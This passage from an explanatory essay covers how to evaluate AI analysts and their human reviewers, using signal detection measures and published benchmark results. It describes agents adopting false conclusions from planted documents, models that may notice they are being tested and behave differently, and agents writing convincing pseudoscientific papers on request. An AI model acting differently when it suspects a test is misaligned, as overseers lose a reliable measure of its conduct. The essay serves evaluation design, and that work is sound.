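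The formula is more useful for working out what the office would have to believe. To keep the total below about two in a million, the risk if the assessment were wrong would have to be under one in 10,000. Accident records from many similar workshops might support that. A second assessment could also help. If each had a 1% chance of a flaw and the flaws were independent, the chance that both were flawed would be one in 10,000, but two assessments built on the same accident model wouldn't be independent.

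### When the verdict is "cannot tell"

If the training report passes every check in the two hours but the earlier wages haven't arrived, a 20% prior chance of a bad comparison group leaves at most a 78% chance that the report is sound. That is above the 71% needed to justify renewal if the gain fades. But the audit gives the official no reason to prefer that starting guess to a 30% chance of a bad comparison group and a 60% chance of sound work, which would lower the limit to 67% and make renewal no longer worthwhile.

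"Cannot tell" is the right verdict here because reasonable guesses about an untested flaw lead to different decisions, and no check in the remaining time can settle the matter. If every reasonable guess led to the same decision, "cannot tell" would be wrong, even if the official were still unsure how large the effect is.

The official should then write down what is missing, who has it and how long it will take to get. If the archive needs two weeks, the delay probably matters little compared with spending $5.16 million on another 1,200 trainees. Asking the AI analyst for a longer report would not help.

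If the office can't wait, it could renew a few hundred places and assign them to applicants by lottery. Applicants who weren't selected would form the comparison group that the first report lacked. If that is impossible too, the office should decide as it would have without the report, using randomized evaluations of similar courses, and leave the $1,912 out of the case for renewal.

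## Designing an evaluation that detects apparent rigor

In the two-hour audit, the official had to guess how often flawed reports pass each check. A national employment ministry that receives hundreds of similar reports could measure that rate instead. The ministry would have to test the AI analyst and the overseer together, because a wrong report causes harm when somebody accepts it.

### Two forms of the same report

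Suppose the ministry collects 200 analyses of training programmes, 100 with a right conclusion and 100 with a wrong one, and prepares each in two forms. The plain form is two pages long and contains the estimate, its interval, the comparison group and the conclusion. The elaborate form contains the same figures and conclusion, plus 38 pages of tables, formulas and discussion of method that have no bearing on whether the conclusion is right. Each reviewer gets a random mixture of right and wrong reports in both forms, but never sees the same analysis twice. Reviewers accept or reject each report, state the probability that its conclusion is right, and name the flaw in any report they reject.

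Because chance decides which form a reviewer sees, a consistent difference in acceptance must come from the added pages. Someone has to confirm beforehand that those pages contain nothing useful. They would have to remove a plot of both groups' wages in earlier years, for example, because reviewers could use it to spot a bad comparison group. The ministry could create a third form by adding the plot to the two plain pages, to see how useful material affects acceptance.

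The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Form | Right reports accepted | Wrong reports accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70% | 40% | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| Elaborate | 85% | 60% | 0.78 | −0.64 |
| Plain, with earlier wages | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 |

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which measures separately how well people tell two things apart and how readily they say yes. It assumes that each report gives the reviewer an impression of soundness, and that the impressions from right reports and from wrong ones form two overlapping bell curves of the same width. The distance between their peaks, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d prime"). The criterion, c, is the reviewer's cut-off for accepting a report, measured from the midpoint between the peaks. A negative c means the reviewer leans towards accepting.

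d′ = z(share of right reports accepted) − z(share of wrong reports accepted)

c = −½ × [z(share of right reports accepted) + z(share of wrong reports accepted)]

As in the backtest formula, z converts a share to a point on the standard normal curve. For the plain form, z(0.70) is 0.524 and z(0.40) is −0.253, so d′ is 0.78 and c is −0.14. For the elaborate form, z(0.85) is 1.036 and z(0.60) is 0.253, so d′ is still 0.78 but c is −0.64. The extra pages made reviewers more willing to accept a report but did not help them tell correct reports from incorrect ones. A real improvement would raise d′ and leave c almost unchanged, as happens with the earlier wages, where d′ rises to 1.37.

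The gap between the two acceptance rates fell from 30 points to 25 with the elaborate form. This does not by itself show a loss of discrimination, because a given shift in the cut-off moves percentages less when they are already near 100%. d′ allows for this, but it relies on the bell curves. The discrimination score, calculated from the reviewers' stated probabilities, provides a check that does not rely on them. A score of 0.5 is chance. If the curves are a fair description, the score should be about 0.71 for the first two forms and 0.83 for the third.

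As with the fictitious model Theta, overall accuracy can make deference look like better judgement. If half the reports are right, padding lowers the reviewers' accuracy from 65% to 62.5%. If 90% are right, padding raises it from 69% to 80.5%, with the same acceptance rates for right and wrong reports as in the first case. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) therefore recommends separating d′, which measures how well reviewers distinguish right reports from wrong ones, from the criterion. An AI recommendation can change the criterion, which is how much evidence a person requires before deciding.

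*Beyond AI advice* (2026), which models advice-taking in the same way, finds that leaning towards acceptance improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person. But a ministry that wants its reviewers to accept more reports can tell them how often the reports are right, without adding 38 pages.

### How real reviewers have scored

In *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), clinicians judged GPT-4's long answers to difficult medical exam questions. They could search the web, and took a median of 29 minutes per question. On the 222 questions with a reliable answer, a clinician working alone accepted 91.9% of the right answers and 55.6% of the wrong ones. These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of 1.26 and a response bias (c) of −0.77, so the clinicians could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent but accepted far too many answers. The researchers had deliberately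 chosen questions that the model mostly got wrong, and didn't tell the clinicians this at first.

AI reviewers can also err in the other direction, by rejecting correct work. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) showed 12 models 114 pairs of programs that describe computer chips, one program at a time. Each pair had one correct program and one faulty one. In total, the models rejected correct programs 325 times and missed faults 59 times. GPT-4.1 missed only 1.8% of the faulty programs, so it would have ranked among the best on a test that counted only missed faults. But it rejected 58.8% of the correct programs, which gives a c of about +1.16.

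The closest existing experiment to the ministry's also used AI reviewers. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five models to accept or reject recommendations for restaurants that had to meet several requirements, such as a French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and low prices. Some recommendations broke one of the requirements. The models saw each recommendation either alone or with one of three accounts of how an assistant had reached it, with the same evidence each time. When the recommendation was wrong, the longest account included a false claim that the assistant had double-checked the broken requirement.

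The models rejected at least 99% of wrong recommendations in every condition. But with the most detailed account they also rejected 60% of the right ones, up from 39% with no account. The response criterion c, which is higher when a reviewer is more inclined to reject, rose from 0.94 to 1.58, while sensitivity, d′, stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7. Elaboration had made these models more inclined to reject recommendations, so an evaluation should look for shifts toward either acceptance or rejection.

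The effect was concentrated in three of the models. One went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%, while two Claude models changed much less. The false rejections happened partly because the reviewers couldn't tell which restaurant each customer review described. Labelling the reviews reduced false rejections for every model, but in the three susceptible models the rate still rose with the length of the account. Chen and colleagues always gave the reviewer the evidence of an error and tested no people, so their result may not apply to an official who has to find out that the comparison group is wrong.

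Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people an AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where the AI was least confident. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, with a gain of 17.4 points where the AI was right and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. People mostly adopted good suggestions and did not get much better at catching bad ones.

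### Finding or making wrong analyses

The ministry's best source of wrong analyses is probably its own AI analyst. If the ministry tests it on past experiments with known answers, some of its reports will be right and others wrong. The wrong reports will contain natural mistakes of the kind the reviewers will meet in their work.

An evaluation can also use natural errors from published research. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) introduced SPOT, a collection of papers whose errors had been acknowledged by their authors or confirmed by a retraction notice. Such collections are small, and AI reviewers improve quickly on them. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) used 29 errors from SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half of them, compared with 21.1% for the best system in the SPOT paper.

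A planted flaw gives the tester more control, because the tester knows where it is and can choose how serious to make it. FindTheFlaws combines planted and natural errors in five datasets:

| Dataset | Material | Where the errors came from |
|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | 95 problems, mainly in mathematics and science | GPT-4 put an error into an expert's solution, and the researchers checked it |
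| Adversarial MedQA | 319 medical exam questions | GPT-4's own mistakes |
| CELS | 452 arguments about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban | Language models argued for both the right and the wrong answer, and experts marked each sentence |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 191 advanced science questions | GPT-4 drafted wrong solutions, and experts revised most of them to fool non-experts |
| Python650 | 648 programming problems | GPT-4 put a bug into half the solutions, and test cases confirmed it |

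On most of these datasets, the best models of early 2025 matched or beat the human experts, with Lojban the clear exception. Recchia and colleagues also scored whether a reviewer could identify the error, which was a different skill from knowing that one existed. GPT-4o judged advanced science solutions about as well as the leading models but was much worse at finding the first mistake in them. Explanations that reached the right verdict for bad reasons were the hardest, and human programmers correctly identified the flaw in only 26% of them.

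The ministry should therefore give credit for a rejection only if the reviewer names the real flaw. A reviewer who rejects nearly everything will reject most wrong reports, often for reasons unrelated to their flaws. In Mahmud's experiment, Llama 3.3 70B called 74% of the faulty programs faulty but correctly explained the fault in only 41%.

The planted errors also need to vary in severity. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors at three levels of severity in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. A subtle numerical error was a small mismatch between the abstract and the text, and a blatant one was a set of percentages that summed to more than 100%. Reviewers also read a clean copy of each paper, which made it possible to count false alarms. The best systems found 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in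 machine learning. In astrophysics, the one system that had to fetch and read the cited papers found 47% of the citation errors, while no other system found more than 27%.

The most useful flaw to plant in the training report would leave every figure consistent. *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (2026) recommends physics errors of this kind, in which the algebra works but the formula doesn't apply to the situation. The equivalent for the ministry would be a tidy analysis that compares trainees with people who had never lost a job.

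### Giving the analyst false sources

An AI analyst can also go wrong because its sources are wrong. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues tested this in July 2026 with "deep research" agents, which search for documents and write long reports. For each of 100 research tasks, they chose a false conclusion and had a model write documents supporting it. They then added these documents to the agents' search results and counted how often the final report endorsed the false conclusion.

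None of the reports adopted the false conclusion when there was no false document. With one false document, an average of 54.7% did, across two agent frameworks running three models each. Adding more documents made little difference, but timing mattered a great deal. When the false material arrived just before the agent wrote its report, 85.5% of reports adopted the conclusion, compared with 40.5% when it was there from the start.

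The experiment also varied how rigorous the false documents looked. Agents adopted the conclusion in 61.0% of cases when the document was styled as a scientific paper and in 37.5% when it was styled as a social media post. They adopted it in 61.0% of cases when the document was attributed to a high-authority institution and in 46.2% when it was attributed to an obscure one. Yet when asked directly, the same three models had each classified every one of these documents as misleading. Telling agents to verify evidence and having a second agent check the finished report both helped, but neither solved the problem. For one model, the two together reduced the rate from 76% to 62%.

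The design lacks documents that support true conclusions. Papers are usually more reliable than social media posts, so an agent that gives them more weight may be following a sensible rule that happened to fail here. If both styles had included true and false conclusions, the researchers could have calculated d′ for each style and seen whether the paper format made the agents worse at telling true conclusions from false ones or just more trusting.

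*PseudoBench* (2026) puts a false premise in the request itself. Seven AI agents received 200 pseudoscientific claims with supposed evidence, such as a design for a perpetual motion machine, and had to write a complete research paper supporting each one. Claude Code refused 4% of the requests outright, OpenClaw refused 3%, and the other five agents refused none. Average times per paper ranged from three and a half to 14 minutes. Agents tended to preserve claims about physics, engineering and the Earth more faithfully than claims about mathematics, which they could check by calculation, or about mystic energy, which didn't resemble science.

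No agent scored above 27.4% for "resistance", the benchmark's headline measure. This score is 100 minus the average of three ratings: the paper's quality, its faithfulness to the claim and its persuasiveness. A paper that refuted the claim could therefore lose up to a third of the points for being well written. The share of papers that abandoned or reversed the claim is easier to interpret. For Codex, it was 7.0% under the original prompt, which asked for support, and 48.5% under a neutral one, with almost no change in the papers' quality. Much of the original result therefore reflects obedience to the prompt. But even without being asked, Codex supported the pseudoscience about half the time, in papers that looked just as good.

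An agent that refused every request would get a perfect score on this test, so the ministry should mix in sound premises that look equally odd.

### Accuracy and confidence at different levels of effort

A second evaluation leaves out the reviewers and tests whether the AI analyst's own extra work is worth having. The ministry gives the analyst a set of problems with known answers, including null data, and runs each problem several times with different limits on computing time or on the number of analyses it may try. At each limit, it records how often the conclusion is right and how confident the analyst says it is. The result might be:

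| Time limit | Right conclusions | Average stated confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 50% | 55% | 5 points |
| 20 minutes | 62% | 68% | 6 points |
| 1 hour | 66% | 80% | 14 points |
| 4 hours | 65% | 90% | 25 points |

On these invented figures, the ministry should stop the analyst after an hour or less, because the first 20 minutes improve accuracy and the last three hours increase only confidence.

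The tester has to limit how long the analyst works. If the analyst decides, it will probably spend longer on hard problems, and long analyses will look worse even if the extra work helps. The ministry should also vary the length of the write-up separately, after the analysis is finished. Changing the length at that point can't affect whether the result is right, so any rise in the analyst's stated confidence with page count is unjustified.

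The slope can differ between models and tasks. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Claude models became less accurate on some puzzles with distracting details as they reasoned for longer, while OpenAI's o3 stayed almost perfect. On another task, OpenAI's models improved with longer reasoning but were still less accurate than Claude Opus 4, even though it got worse. A rising curve is therefore no reason to prefer one analyst to another whose curve is higher. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* found that longer reasoning increased overconfidence. The models in both papers are now old, so the ministry would have to draw the curve for its own analyst.

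When a model reasons can matter more than how much it reasons. Mahmud tested three models that had first judged code "correct" or "buggy" and then explained why. Telling them to trace the program's logic step by step, but still after the verdict, tripled the length of their answers and lowered accuracy by about a point. Asking for the explanation before the verdict, without that instruction, raised accuracy by eight points on average. Doing both raised it by 11 to 16 points. The step-by-step reasoning helped only when it came early enough to affect the answer, which a reader couldn't have determined from its length alone.

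### How many judgements the experiment needs

A small reviewer experiment can detect that people have become more willing to accept reports, but not whether they have become worse at judging them. The variance of each z value is approximately:

variance of z(p) = p × (1 − p) ÷ (n × h²)

Here p is the acceptance rate, n is the number of judgements behind it, and h is the height of the standard normal curve at z(p). With 100 judgements for each of the four acceptance rates across the plain and elaborate forms, the difference in d′ has a standard error of about 0.27. A measured difference of zero would then be compatible with elaboration raising or lowering d′ by as much as 0.53, about two thirds of the value of d′.

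To have an 80% chance of detecting the shift in c from −0.14 to −0.64, the ministry needs about 55 judgements per acceptance rate, or 220 in total. Detecting the rise in d′ from 0.78 to 1.37 takes about 160 per rate, or 640 in total. At the clinicians' pace of 29 minutes per judgement, those 640 would take roughly 310 hours.

These figures assume independent judgements. Ten people who read the same report tend to make the same mistake, and if their verdicts have a correlation of 0.2, they count as only 3.6 independent readers. Showing each analysis in both forms reduces this problem, because a report that is hard to judge affects both sides of the comparison. Using more analyses, with fewer reviewers for each, addresses the rest. Chen and colleagues collected 4,551 judgements, but on only 19 tasks.

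### Whose verdict counts as right

Expert opinion is a poor standard for scoring reviewers. Miao and colleagues had a panel with doctoral-level training in statistics judge 40 AI analyses, but its members' agreement was only 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An AI reviewer matched the panel's majority verdict on 28 of the 40. Experts may still be the right reviewers to test if they will review analyses in practice, but the ministry should score their verdicts against experiments or simulated data.

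Where no such answer exists, the tester can drop the disputed cases. Recchia and colleagues set aside 97 of the 319 medical questions because neither clinician had chosen the official answer. This makes the answer key more trustworthy but also removes some of the hardest questions, a problem with no good remedy.

The reports assumed to be correct also need checking. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published AI papers, and people confirmed 263 of them. Automatic scoring would penalize a reviewer for finding a real mistake in a "clean" report, so a person has to check the flaws that reviewers name. Planted flaws can also be harmless. An audit in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) judged only 33 of 40 planted errors valid. Mahmud found that six of 120 supposedly faulty programs were correct, and that those six accounted for half of the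 faults the models had apparently missed.

### When planted flaws are too easy

Reviewers usually find planted flaws more easily than natural ones. Mahmud compared the two on the same 42 chip designs, and 12 models missed 9 of 504 planted flaws and 28 of 504 natural ones. A planted flaw often changed a single symbol, while a natural one was in code that a model had written to look right.

Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, found a larger gap. They planted 1,164 contradictions in conference papers, and their best system caught over 70% of those that contradicted a main claim. On papers that authors had withdrawn because of an error, it raised a concern similar to the author's in only 26% of cases. Most of the withdrawn papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics, so a difference in subject may explain part of the gap.

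One partial remedy is to delete information instead of inserting a mistake. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) found that the first errors planted in psychology papers were too easy, so he or she removed key information from some papers, such as how the main measure was calculated. The best system then found 71 of 100 errors, and the seven that every system missed were all omissions. Another remedy, used in *FLAWS* (2025), is to have a model write errors that undermine each paper's central claims instead of choosing from a fixed list. The ministry should still include some natural errors and report the scores on natural and planted errors separately, because a good score on planted errors alone would make the reviewers look safer than they are.

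### Leaks, recognized tests and training to the score

An AI reviewer may have seen the original paper in training, or may find it online and compare the two versions. Zubeldia and colleagues used papers that appeared after the training cutoff of every model they tested. Teo and colleagues switched off web search for the withdrawn papers because the reasons for withdrawal were public. The ministry can again use unpublished results.

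A model that has never seen the answer may still infer from an unusually tidy dataset that it is being tested, and take more care than it would in ordinary work. No known precaution eliminates this risk, but the ministry can reduce it by reusing real requests, file names and messy records, and by mixing test cases into the analyst's normal workload. It can also search transcripts for remarks about being tested, though finding none is only weak evidence that the model didn't notice the test.

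Human reviewers also respond to what they know about a test. Partway through the medical study, the researchers told the clinicians that the model got only 20% of such questions right. One clinician's agreement with the model fell from 69.1% to 57.6%. The others, who had split the questions between them, still agreed with it about 54% of the time. If the ministry's reviewers know that half the reports are wrong, they will probably accept fewer than they would at work. This should affect the comparison between plain and elaborate forms less, because reviewers have the same expectation of both.

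Once a score matters commercially, developers will train for it. Litvak published the psychology papers with their planted errors and acknowledges that this makes them useless as a test. PseudoBench released 200 claims and kept the other 1,071 for later. Secrecy helps, but a developer who submits 50 versions of a model and sells the one with the best score still benefits from luck, like the investor who keeps the best of 45 worthless strategies. The ministry can limit each developer to a few attempts and write new cases every year.

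An evaluation can also make its score harder to game by counting errors in both directions, so that accepting everything or rejecting everything gives a d′ of zero. But a developer could still train an analyst to produce whatever persuades this panel of reviewers. The only lasting protection is to keep comparing accepted reports with later evidence, such as results from allocating some training places by lottery each year.
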